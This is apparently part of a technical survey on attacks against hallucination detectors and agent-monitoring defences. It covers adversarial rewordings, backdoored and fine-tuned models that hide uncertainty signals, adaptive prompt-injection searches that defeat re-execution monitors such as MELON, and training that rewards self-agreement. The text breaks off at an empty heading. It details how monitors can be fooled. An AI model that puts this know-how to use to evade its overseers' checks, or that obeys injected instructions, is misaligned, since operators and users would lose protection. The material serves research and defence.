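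The errors prove that a model can be wrong and fully consistent under normal operation, so an optimizer does not have to create that state from nothing. If a model makes self-consistent errors on 2% of questions, someone who can choose among 200 questions would expect the detector to fail on four of them, with no change to their wording. They would need to know the right answers to recognize those four.

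Training can also leave a model with self-consistent errors, without anyone searching for questions that elicit them. If a developer rewards agreement among the model's answers, these errors already receive the full reward, so the reward does not push the model to correct them. An attacker who controls the input and wants a particular falsehood has a harder task, because they must get the model to produce it and then repeat it each time the detector samples an answer.

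## Attacks on hallucination detectors through the prompt and through the weights

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording can get it wrong in another, and since 2025 researchers have been able to automatically find natural-sounding wordings that cause wrong answers. They counted these errors but did not check whether a consistency detector would have flagged them. Researchers have also altered a model's weights in ways that reduced several hallucination detectors to chance performance. But those detectors use the model's internal signals from a single pass, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors that compare repeated samples.

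### Rewordings that lead to wrong answers

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model answer it wrongly. One example replaces "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" In each round, a language model proposes rewordings, and the search keeps those that most increase the probability of one chosen wrong answer. A second language model rejects any that change the meaning.

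The experiment covered seven models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and 347 multiple-choice questions. Every model favoured the correct option when given the original wording. An attack counted as successful if, in at least one of 30 tries, the model picked a wrong option and its explanation contained a hallucination.

| Model | Original wording | GCG (older attack) | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
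| Llama 3 3B | 48% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 10% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 0.6% | 37% |

GCG, which swaps individual tokens and tends to produce gibberish, did worse than leaving the question unchanged. This is because the nonsense string it starts from makes the chosen wrong answer less likely, and the search never fully reverses that drop. On the two commercial models, the original wording mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and SECA raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points on most subjects.

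Because these are best-of-30 figures, a question counts the same whether the model fails once or 30 times. By this measure, Llama 3 3B failed on 48% of unaltered questions that it usually gets right. Qwen2.5 7B's rate of 37% over 30 tries could reflect a single-try rate anywhere from 1.5%, if all questions are equally vulnerable, to 37%, if the vulnerable ones fail every time. A consistency detector such as SelfCheckGPT would flag a wrong answer in the first case, because it disagrees with nearly every other sample, but not in the second, where all the samples agree on it.

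Some of the successes may also come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Liang and colleagues report almost no such errors, but they checked for them with the same model that had approved the rewordings. Two people who reviewed a sample of its verdicts agreed with only 77% and 68% of its approvals.

### Queries that pull answers away from a document

Many commercial systems retrieve documents and have the model answer from them. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (August 2026) attacked such systems by changing only the user's query. A language-model judge decided whether each answer was faithful to the documents. They tested five open and five closed models on 100 examples from each of three datasets.

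One of the strongest attacks was a version of SECA that needs only the model's text output. On the FaithEval dataset, it cut the share of faithful answers from 72% to 22% for GPT-5-mini and from 92% to 38% for GPT-5-chat. On the other two datasets, GPT-5-mini's share fell from 94% to 72% and from 100% to 76%. Larger Llama models were more accurate on ordinary queries but not consistently harder to attack.

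The largest drops do not measure how often the models invented facts. FaithEval uses deliberately false documents to test whether a model follows its source even when the source contradicts common knowledge, so an "unfaithful" answer may be true. When Sharma and colleagues sorted the failures by type, 29% of those from the output-only version of SECA involved faulty reasoning, 23% declining or hedging, and only 11% unsupported content. (A failure could belong to several types or none.) There is little reason for a detector to flag an admission that the model cannot answer.

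On the open models, the most successful method usually left the question unchanged and appended at most three tokens. It cut Llama 3.2 3B's share of faithful FaithEval answers from 52% to 10%. The added tokens carry no meaning, so the failures show how sensitive the models are to trivial changes in the input.

### Would a consistency detector notice?

Neither study tested its attacks against a consistency detector. Sharma and colleagues always took the model's most likely words, so each query produced only one answer, with no other samples to compare it with. They list self-consistency checks among the defences that future work should test. Liang and colleagues allowed 30 tries per question but counted only whether any of them succeeded.

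The effect of an attack on semantic entropy probably depends on how far it shifts the model toward a wrong answer. If a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, the entropy is 0.20 when the wrong answer has a probability of 5%, rises to 0.69 at 50%, and falls back to 0.20 at 95%. An attack that stops at 50% therefore makes the model look less certain than before, while one that reaches 95% makes the wrong answer look as stable as the right one did. SECA's objective pushes toward a stable wrong answer without any knowledge of the detector, because it rewards a higher probability for a single wrong answer. If the search can push that probability close to 100%, resampling answers to the attacked wording won't reveal the error.

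*LLM Lies* (2023) tested an early defence that refuses to answer when the entropy of the model's first predicted token is too high. With the threshold set to let every ordinary question through, the defence refused 46.1% of one kind of attack prompt and 61.5% of another. About half of the attack prompts still got through, even though they do not seem to have been designed with the threshold in mind.

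Comparing several wordings should work better, since an attack that depends on one misleading phrasing may fail once the detector rewrites it. The model answers at least one other wording correctly, and Liang and colleagues expect harmful rewordings to be rare. A rewrite would also probably drop stray tokens at the end of the query. However, successful SECA prompts tend to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, and a rewrite that keeps this style might keep the error too.

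Results on ordinary questions are less encouraging. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ways of estimating confidence on four reasoning models, including the commercial GPT-5.6 Luna. Comparing answers across rewordings was hardly better than comparing answers to the same prompt repeated. This is consistent with the argument above, because SECA selects errors that depend on wording and ordinary errors need not. But it suggests that mild paraphrases may change a reasoning model's answers too little to expose a problem.

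Biéchy and colleagues got more varied answers by using jailbreak techniques, such as adding random characters, drawing a word in text symbols or splitting the question into pieces. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the share of samples that agree and the share of answers that are right. Their best method reduced this error by 15.8% on average compared with plain resampling, while the best existing method reduced it by 3.1%. A defender could use the same changes to test whether an answer is stable, but the study didn't examine whether an attacker could defeat such a test.

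An adaptive attacker could respond by scoring each candidate on a set of rewordings and keeping only those whose wrong answer persists across most of them. The image attackers did the equivalent when they averaged over a defence's random noise. The text version would take many more queries, and fewer candidates would qualify.

### A backdoor that raises uncertainty

An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't have to search for a new wording for each question. In an early demonstration, *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four open models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. The models behaved normally without the trigger. When it was present, they spread their probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question, but their top choice stayed the same.

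Two thousand training questions were enough to plant the backdoor. With a short piece of text as the trigger, the attack succeeded on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth, where success meant any increase in uncertainty. The effect mostly carried over to medical questions, although the success rate on Mistral 7B fell to 57.2%. Zeng and colleagues tried another round of fine-tuning on clean questions in one model, and the backdoor still worked fully.

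The attack makes good answers look doubtful rather than hiding bad ones. It could still cause so many false alarms that the operator raises the detector's threshold or switches it off. The method trains the model towards a distribution that the attacker picks, so in principle the attacker could pick one concentrated on a single wrong answer, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

Their attack also changes what a sampling detector would measure. If six options have nearly equal probabilities, repeated samples will scatter over all six, and semantic entropy will be close to its maximum of 1.79. Most of those samples will differ from the top option, so the answer is "unchanged" only if the system always picks the most likely one.

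### Hiding internal signals with CORVUS

*CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed attack on hallucination detectors through the weights. It fine-tuned four open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B) so that their internal signals would no longer reveal hallucinations, while the detectors stayed frozen.

The training targeted three groups of signals: how uncertain the model is about each next word, how widely its internal representations of the answer's words are spread, and how strongly each word in the answer attends to itself. It changed less than 0.5% of the parameters and used 1,000 general instructions that were unrelated to the test data and had no hallucination labels. The training objective also included ordinary text prediction to keep the model usable.

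Min and colleagues fed each model a prompt together with an answer from a benchmark in which people had already marked the hallucinations, and read the model's internal signals as it processed the text. They used the same answers before and after the fine-tuning, so any change in a detector's score came from the attack on the model and not from the wording. But the models had not written these answers, so the test does not measure how well the detectors recognize hallucinations in text a model generates itself.

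One of the six detectors was a semantic entropy probe, which Kossen and colleagues developed to avoid the extra computation of sampling. To build one, developers sample many answers to each training question and calculate their semantic entropy. They then train a small classifier to predict that number from one of the model's internal states. The trained probe uses this state, from a single pass through the model, to estimate how much the answers would vary, without generating any of them.

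The other detectors also need only one pass. Perplexity and window entropy use the model's word probabilities, and window entropy scores the answer by its most uncertain point. The hidden and attention scores come from a method called LLM-Check. ICR-probe is a classifier that uses changes in the model's internal representations from layer to layer.

| Detector (AUROC before → after) | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
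|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Window entropy | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Hidden score | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Attention score | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.72 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.46 |
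| ICR-probe | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.77 → 0.60 |

The semantic entropy probe's score fell the most, from 0.683 to 0.412 on Llama 3. The largest fall for the attention score was from 0.736 to 0.481, on Llama 2. A score of 0.41 is worse than guessing, so the probe now tended to rate true answers as more suspect than false ones. An auditor could reverse the probe's verdicts and get 0.59, but would need labelled answers from the altered model to know that they should be reversed.

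The attack hardly changed the scores of three of the six detectors. One of them, window entropy, even improved slightly on two models, although Min and colleagues write that the attack degrades all the detectors. These three scores had little room to fall, since none was above 0.61 on any model before the attack, and perplexity was barely better than guessing. The evidence of real damage comes from the other three detectors, the attention score and the two probes.

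The fine-tuned models still wrote readable answers to 500 prompts, but Min and colleagues did not test whether those answers had become less accurate. Their attack hides signs of a hallucination without correcting the answer. It needs access to the weights, so it threatens open and self-hosted models more than commercial ones that users reach only through a prompt.

### Lost calibration and lost separability

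An attack can defeat a frozen detector in two ways. It can shift all the scores so that the old threshold no longer separates good answers from bad ones, which a new threshold fixes. Or it can mix up the scores of good and bad answers so that no threshold works. AUROC measures only the second kind of damage, because it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

Min and colleagues also set thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate on the original models and kept them fixed. After the attack, the hidden and attention scores detected no hallucinations on any of the four models. On Vicuna, the hidden score's detection rate fell from 9.6% to 0% while its AUROC stayed at 0.58. The score still ranked outputs as well as before, but every hallucination now fell on the unflagged side of the threshold.

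Detection rates were low even before the attack. At a 5% false-positive rate, flagging answers at random would catch 5% of the hallucinations. Perplexity caught between 2% and 4%, the hidden score between 7% and 10%, and the attention score between 10% and 26%. The paper also reports that ICR-probe caught 98.3% on the original Llama 2, but that can't be right at this false-positive rate, because it would imply an AUROC of at least 0.93, and the reported AUROC is 0.71.

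To separate the two effects, Min and colleagues reset the thresholds on the altered Llama 2, keeping false positives at or below 5%.

| Detector (Llama 2 7B) | Caught before the attack | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.6% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Window entropy | 7.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Hidden score | 9.0% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Attention score | 10.2% | 0% | 1.8% |

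The hidden score recovered completely, so the attack had mainly disrupted its calibration. The attention score did not recover, because the scores of true and false answers overlapped after the attack. The differences involve few answers. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 167 hallucinations, so the hidden score would have detected 15 before the attack and 18 after the reset.

Lost calibration matters more if someone swaps the model after the operator has set the detector's thresholds, because the detector may then stop raising alarms without any visible fault. An operator who downloads an already doctored model will probably set the thresholds on that model, which undoes this part of the damage.

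Some of the other comparisons in the table of AUROCs are less reliable than they look, because the test examples seem to have changed between the measurements before and after the attack. On three of the models, several detectors that caught nothing after the attack had exactly the same accuracy, 36.3%. A test set with 36.3% true answers would produce this, but the figures before the attack fit an even split. The two largest falls, for the attention score on Llama 2 and the probe on Llama 3, do not have this problem, since their figures fit an even split both before and after.

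In a further experiment on Llama 2, training that targeted only the uncertainty about the next word changed the AUROCs of perplexity and window entropy by less than 0.02, probably because the model became more certain about true and false answers alike, which preserves their order. Semantic entropy could behave the same way. Suppose two false answers score 1.61 and 0.90, a true one scores 0.33, and training halves all three. The AUROC is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses the second false answer, which scores 0.45. To destroy the ranking, an attacker has to reduce the entropy of false answers more than that of true ones, or reduce both to zero.

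### Direct tests of sampling detectors

No published study appears to have optimized an attack directly against SelfCheckGPT, or against semantic entropy calculated from real samples, and measured how many false answers the detector still caught. CORVUS comes closest in name because it includes a semantic entropy probe, but the probe only predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state. An attack can disturb that state while the model's answers vary as much as before. The CORVUS attack might also have made the answers less varied, since it aimed partly to lower uncertainty about the next word. Min and colleagues didn't sample answers from the altered models to check.

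Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked seven measures of a model's confidence. One of them tests how stable an answer is by disturbing the model internally rather than by resampling answers. They changed images slightly, within the usual limit of 8/255, and tried to lower the model's apparent confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. They required each answer to stay the same, character for character.

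Across four models and three datasets, the typical AUROC fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to 0.09 or less, and the stability measure fell below 0.5 in every case. These results assume the attacker knows which answers are right. An attacker without that knowledge, who treated confident answers as right, lowered AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested this way, which is still worse than guessing.

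Such results may not carry over to sampling detectors, whose only information about the model comes from its next-word probabilities. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the attack while keeping those probabilities close to their original values, 62% of the effect remained. An attack can therefore corrupt an internal confidence signal while leaving the sampled answers much as they were, although the limit was loose enough to let a fifty-fifty choice shift to about 80/20. They left estimators that draw several answers out of their main tests, but they cite a 2025 study by Bakman and colleagues in which changes to the prompt made uncertainty estimators rank answers less accurately.

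Direct evidence that fine-tuning can change semantic entropy computed from samples comes from work meant to improve the detector. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B produced identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset. They trained three models to express each correct answer in several ways, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning as well as wording.

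The full method modestly raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, by 0.02 to 0.11 over the untrained models. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for part of this, and the gain over fine-tuning alone was 0.01 to 0.04. An attacker would want the opposite effect and would need to keep only one chosen falsehood the same, which is a narrower task than making errors in general vary.

An attacker might not have to teach the model each falsehood separately. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained models on the biographies of invented people and made surnames predict facts such as a person's employer or city of birth. The models learned to guess confidently from the surname, so the stronger the link, the worse single-pass detectors did on questions about other people. Most did poorly when the surname determined the fact 90% of the time.

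They did not try to deceive a detector, and this part of the study did not compare repeated samples. In a separate test on existing models, including GPT-5, they drew ten answers to each factual question. The answers agreed more often when the names in the question and the answer appeared together in many Wikipedia articles, even when the answers were wrong. How often the names appear together is only a rough measure of what the models learned in training. A direct test would plant such a link in a model, ask about people it has never seen, and measure the semantic entropy of its sampled answers.

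## Attacks on agent monitors that run the task twice

An AI agent that goes wrong can send money or delete files before anyone reads its output. One cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working. The agent may follow those instructions instead of the user's, because language models do not reliably separate commands from data.

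Re-execution monitors look for misbehaviour by running the agent twice. Researchers have optimized attacks against one of them, MELON, so the evidence is more direct than for SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy.

### Agreement as the alarm

An agent doing its job chooses actions that depend on what the user asked for. A hijacked agent chooses actions that depend on the injected text, so it should choose them whatever the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this difference into a test:

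1. Before the agent acts, record the tool call it proposes.
2. Give the same agent everything its tools have returned so far, but replace the user's task with a neutral one, such as summarizing the material and following any instructions in it.
3. Store every tool call that the agent proposes in this masked run.
4. Stop the agent if its real proposal closely resembles a stored call.

Suppose a user wants a summary of today's emails, and the agent proposes to send a message to a stranger. If the masked run also proposes a message to that stranger, the instruction probably came from the emails. MELON keeps the masked run's calls from earlier steps because that run has no user task to finish first and may reach the injected task sooner. It also ignores details that vary harmlessly, so it compares an email's recipient but not its wording.

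These monitors raise an alarm when the two runs agree, whereas a hallucination check raises one when the outputs disagree. An attacker trying to evade MELON therefore wants the outputs to differ, while one trying to evade semantic entropy wants them to stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four fixed styles of injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. The version they used has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases.

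| Model | Attack success without defence | Attack success with MELON | Ordinary tasks completed without defence | Ordinary tasks completed with MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.24% | 80% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 0.95% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.27% | 75% | 64% |

On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document, for example to pay a bill that named the account to pay. Zhu and colleagues count these as real risks, since an attacker could have written the document. But people also want agents to do tasks like paying bills, and MELON cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one by testing whether the document caused the action.

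Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 48 worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something, and MELON checks only tool calls. In the other 18, the tool calls in the two runs did not match, although nobody had designed the attacks to cause this. Sometimes the real run reused information it already had while the masked run fetched it again.

### What the proof assumes

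The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof concerns an extended version that makes n masked runs, each with a different neutral task, and averages n similarity scores between 0 and 1. It raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected score when the agent has been hijacked. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

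P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, the chance of a miss is at most e^(−8), or about 0.0003. Zhu and colleagues report 0.00018, which does not follow from their formula. A matching bound limits false alarms if ordinary actions have an expected score below the threshold.

The inequality requires the scores to be independent, and the bound on misses also requires μ to exceed θ. Even if μ is 0.7 for a typical injection, an attacker can try to violate the second condition by searching for an unusual one that the masked runs seldom repeat. If its expected score is 0.3, the same inequality limits the chance of catching it to 0.0003, and each further masked run makes a miss more certain. The proof therefore accounts for unlucky choices of neutral tasks, but not for an attack optimized against the comparison. The results in the table also come from only one neutral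 task.

### Independent attacks on MELON

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later published at USENIX Security 2026), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including MELON. They used an automated search in which one language model proposed texts to inject and another scored how close each came to succeeding against the defended agent. The search used these scores to guide the next proposals, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

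On Llama 3.3 70B, the search bypassed MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. By chance, it had found injections that caused the malicious tool call in the real run but not in the masked run. When the attacking model had MELON's method and code, it deliberately tried to produce that difference and succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

MELON can raise an alarm only if the injected text has a similar effect under both tasks. If the agent misbehaves under the user's task but not under the neutral one, the comparison finds no match, however accurate the similarity measure is. Keeping the neutral task secret would help somewhat, but the 76% shows that an attacker doesn't need to know it.

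The same search on undefended agents gives a better idea of what MELON contributed:

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, MELON | Search, no defence | Search, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 23% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection | 5% | 0% | 96% | 84% |

MELON lowered the search's attack success rate by between 4 and 12 percentage points, and 4 points is about three of the 80 scenarios. It did not slow the search on Llama, where a typical successful attack took 13 queries with MELON and 14 without it. On GPT-5 Mini, it roughly doubled the number of queries, from 58 to 110.

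Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which produced 69 successful injections against MELON, all on a single pairing of a user task with an attacker's task. With MELON running, the success rate per attempt fell in five of the six model settings, most sharply from 11.1% to 0.4%, and rose from 1.9% to 2.4% in the sixth. The participants did not know whether a defence was running. MELON seems to have made each human attempt less likely to work, which matters if an attempt takes time or money, or if someone notices the failures.

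In *AttriGuard*, a second team (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted the same kind of search and ran it on 61 AgentDojo cases. A fixed attack never got past MELON in these cases, but the search did in 82% of them within 200 queries and in 90% within 500.

MELON's results against fixed attacks also look weaker when other researchers test it. On Llama 3.3 70B, He and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 10.5% with MELON and 15.5% without it, though their set of attacks partly differed from the one behind the original 1.27%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) built new cases from a list of attack properties and found that attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% with no defence. Those percentages fit a set of 40 cases, so the difference may be a single case.

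A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate while leaving the system useless. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences on question answering from poisoned documents, using an attack aimed at the paper's own method. Few attacks succeeded against MELON, mostly because it discarded the documents, and the system answered only 9.8% of questions correctly on one dataset and 0.9% on a longer version of it.

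### Monitors that look for disagreement

AttriGuard, the monitor that He and colleagues proposed, also runs the agent twice but reverses MELON's alarm. In the second run, it keeps the user's task and rewrites the tool outputs to preserve their facts but weaken any instructions in them. For example, it changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." AttriGuard allows an action if the agent still proposes it in the second run and blocks it otherwise. The second run repeats the first run's earlier actions exactly, so that small differences in planning don't build up into false alarms.

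This approach resembles a hallucination check that rewords the question, and in both cases the attacker must produce behaviour that survives the rewording. The strength of the rewording matters a great deal. On GPT-4.1-mini, one fixed attack got past the mildest version 12.2% of the time and never got past two stronger versions.

He and colleagues gave their search a description of AttriGuard and a summary of which calls it had blocked. The search succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit on Gemini from 200 to 500 queries did not increase the success rate, although the same change had helped against MELON. This is the best result against an adaptive attack for any monitor in this group, but it covers only 61 cases and comes from AttriGuard's designers, just as the early favourable results for image detectors came from the designers of those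 detectors. He and colleagues say that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for AttriGuard. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.5% to 7.3% of the time, depending on the model, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. On 96 longer workflows, in which the injected text took effect only after several steps, 71 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing method, as He and colleagues were when they tested MELON, and neither team had much reason to tune the competitor's method.

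AgentSentry compares up to four versions of each step, which differ in whether they include the user's task and whether they include a cleaned copy of the retrieved text. It also tracks how the comparisons change over several steps. In tests with fixed attacks, no attack succeeded in any of 949 cases on any of three models. On the 96 longer workflows, 11 attacks succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive test of AgentSentry with 36 attack variants designed around its mechanisms. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The two that got through supplied a false fact, such as the wrong recipient, instead of an instruction. Removing commands leaves the false fact in place, so the agent makes the same mistake in both runs, which is the agent equivalent of a self-consistent error. The 36 prepared variants also cover far less than a search that makes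 hundreds of attempts on each case and adjusts after each failure.

### Monitors that alter the prompt

Two methods from 2023, SmoothLLM and JailGuard, apply the same idea to prompts that users write themselves, mainly to defend against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's responses. It classifies each response as harmful or harmless and returns one from the majority. JailGuard also alters copies of the prompt, but it measures how much the responses differ and flags the prompt if they differ too much.

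Both methods rely on attacks being more fragile than ordinary requests. This is plausible for attacks made of odd strings of tokens, which a few changed characters can break. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences should survive more such changes, for the same reason that an ordinary request does.

Voting makes an attack less likely to succeed if it usually fails on a single copy, and more likely to succeed if it usually works. Suppose SmoothLLM uses ten copies and an attack succeeds if it works on at least six. An attack that works on each copy independently with probability 0.3 succeeds 5% of the time, but one that works with probability 0.8 succeeds 97% of the time. An attacker could search for the stronger kind by scoring each candidate on many altered copies. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption about how fragile the attack is.

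Nasr and colleagues did not include SmoothLLM or JailGuard among the twelve defences they attacked, so their high success rates are not direct evidence about either method. The closest measured evidence is about how large the alteration must be. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AgentSentry's neutral task with a paraphrase, attack success on one set of office tasks rose from 0% to 21%, nearly the 22.5% they measured with the cleaning of retrieved text switched off. The small change to the prompt left the agent behaving much as before, so there was little difference to detect.

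### Does evasion weaken the attack?

An attacker's text has to both hijack the agent and pass the monitor, and changes that help with one may hurt the other. If this conflict were severe, a monitor could protect users even when attackers knew how to evade it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result of this kind in *RedVisor*, though the system they test is not a consistency detector. RedVisor adds a small trained component to a language model so that it first writes an analysis of any injected instructions it finds, then answers the user with that analysis in view. Liu and colleagues used GCG, the token-swapping method, to try to make RedVisor report that it had found no injection.

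| Model | Overlap between marked text and true injection, ordinary attacks | Overlap, GCG aimed at the detector | Attack success, ordinary attacks | Attack success, GCG aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Detection became less accurate, but attacks succeeded hardly more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes needed to evade the detector garbled the injected command, so the model no longer followed it.

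The figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that RedVisor's warning protected the model. An overlap of 0.82 means that RedVisor still located most of the injected text, so the warning may have been enough. Running the same altered injections on the undefended model would separate the two explanations. If they failed there too, the optimization had damaged them.

Another weakness is that GCG optimized only for evasion, with no reward for keeping the command effective. A separate GCG attack in the same paper optimized only for making the model obey the command, ignored the detector, and never succeeded. As with the image detectors, an attack that pursues only one of two necessary goals can fail even when inputs that achieve both are common.

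GCG is also poorly suited to finding these attacks, as it was to finding hallucination prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes gradient-based attacks on text as still unreliable, recommends methods that work on the text directly, and criticizes evaluations that run a generic optimizer without adapting it to the defence. One failed GCG run is therefore weak evidence that evading the monitor conflicts with making the attack work.

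The search against MELON gives a better estimate of how much evading the monitor reduces an attack's effectiveness, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious task with the monitor running. The search's success rate was a few percentage points lower with MELON than without it, perhaps because evading the monitor sometimes conflicts with getting the agent to carry out the task. For most scenarios, though, the search found a text that did both.

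## Training runs that reward agreement

Training can put pressure on a consistency-based detector even when nobody is trying to evade it. Since 2025, several research groups have rewarded language models for agreeing with themselves, to improve reasoning without an answer key. They did not set out to test detectors, but consistency-based detectors measure the same agreement, so these runs are the most direct evidence available on training pressure. In many runs, accuracy rose, sometimes as much as with correct labels. In others, it rose and then collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to every question.

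### Majority-vote reward and its relatives

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the correct answer with the most common one:

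1. Sample a group of solutions to the same problem.
2. Find the most common final answer in the group.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights so that solutions with an above-average reward become more likely.

Suppose ten answers to a problem split 6/3/1, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6, so the six matching solutions score 0.4 above average and the other four score 0.6 below it. If all ten agree, every solution earns the average reward, and training on that problem stops changing the model, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

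The average reward is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. It reaches 1 exactly when count-based semantic entropy reaches 0, so a model that earns the full reward on a question also gets the best possible score from the detector.

Other rewards resemble the detectors even more closely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes EMPO, which groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and bases its reward on those groups. It also describes TTRL, which applies a majority-vote reward to unlabelled test questions.

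A third kind of reward is based on the model's confidence in each word rather than on its final answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested one called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages this over the response. Related methods reward low next-word entropy directly. These rewards target the signals that perplexity and other single-pass detectors use, not the agreement between samples.

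### What the reward does to one question

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π is the original distribution over answers, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the weight of a KL penalty, the distribution that best trades reward against penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and a second wrong answer 25% of the time. Let β be 0.5, and let the majority label stay fixed on the first wrong answer. The update multiplies that answer's probability by e², or about 7.39, and rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. The last column shows the result of repeating the update, starting from the trained model.

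| | Original model | After one update | After a second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, favoured at the start | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Chance that at least nine of ten samples give the favoured answer | 0.2% | 48% | 97% |

One update halves the entropy and cuts accuracy from 35% to 10%. An operator who accepts answers when the split is nine to one or better would almost never have accepted the favoured wrong answer before training, but would accept it about half the time after one update. If the favoured answer had been right, the entropies would have been the same but accuracy would have risen from 40% to 83%, which is another example of the equal-scores problem.

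A penalty always measured against the original model would hold the favoured answer at 0.83. The much smaller weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used imposes almost no such limit.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. If y* is the answer the model favours at the start, training on majority votes drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is correct. Their proof follows the logarithm of that probability. To a first approximation, each update raises it by

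η π(y*) ‖∇ log π(y*)‖²,

where η is the learning rate and the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. Other answers earn no reward and add nothing. The logarithm therefore keeps rising, and it can't go above 0, the value at which the probability is 1.

A probability that keeps rising could still level off below 1. This cannot happen in the proof's simplified model, where each answer has its own adjustable number, because the increase vanishes only when the probability is already 1. A bigger problem is that the proof treats the most probable answer as the winner of every vote. If a model favours a wrong answer by 55% to 45%, the right answer still wins 38% of nine-sample votes, and each of those wins moves the model towards the right answer.

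### Early lock-in

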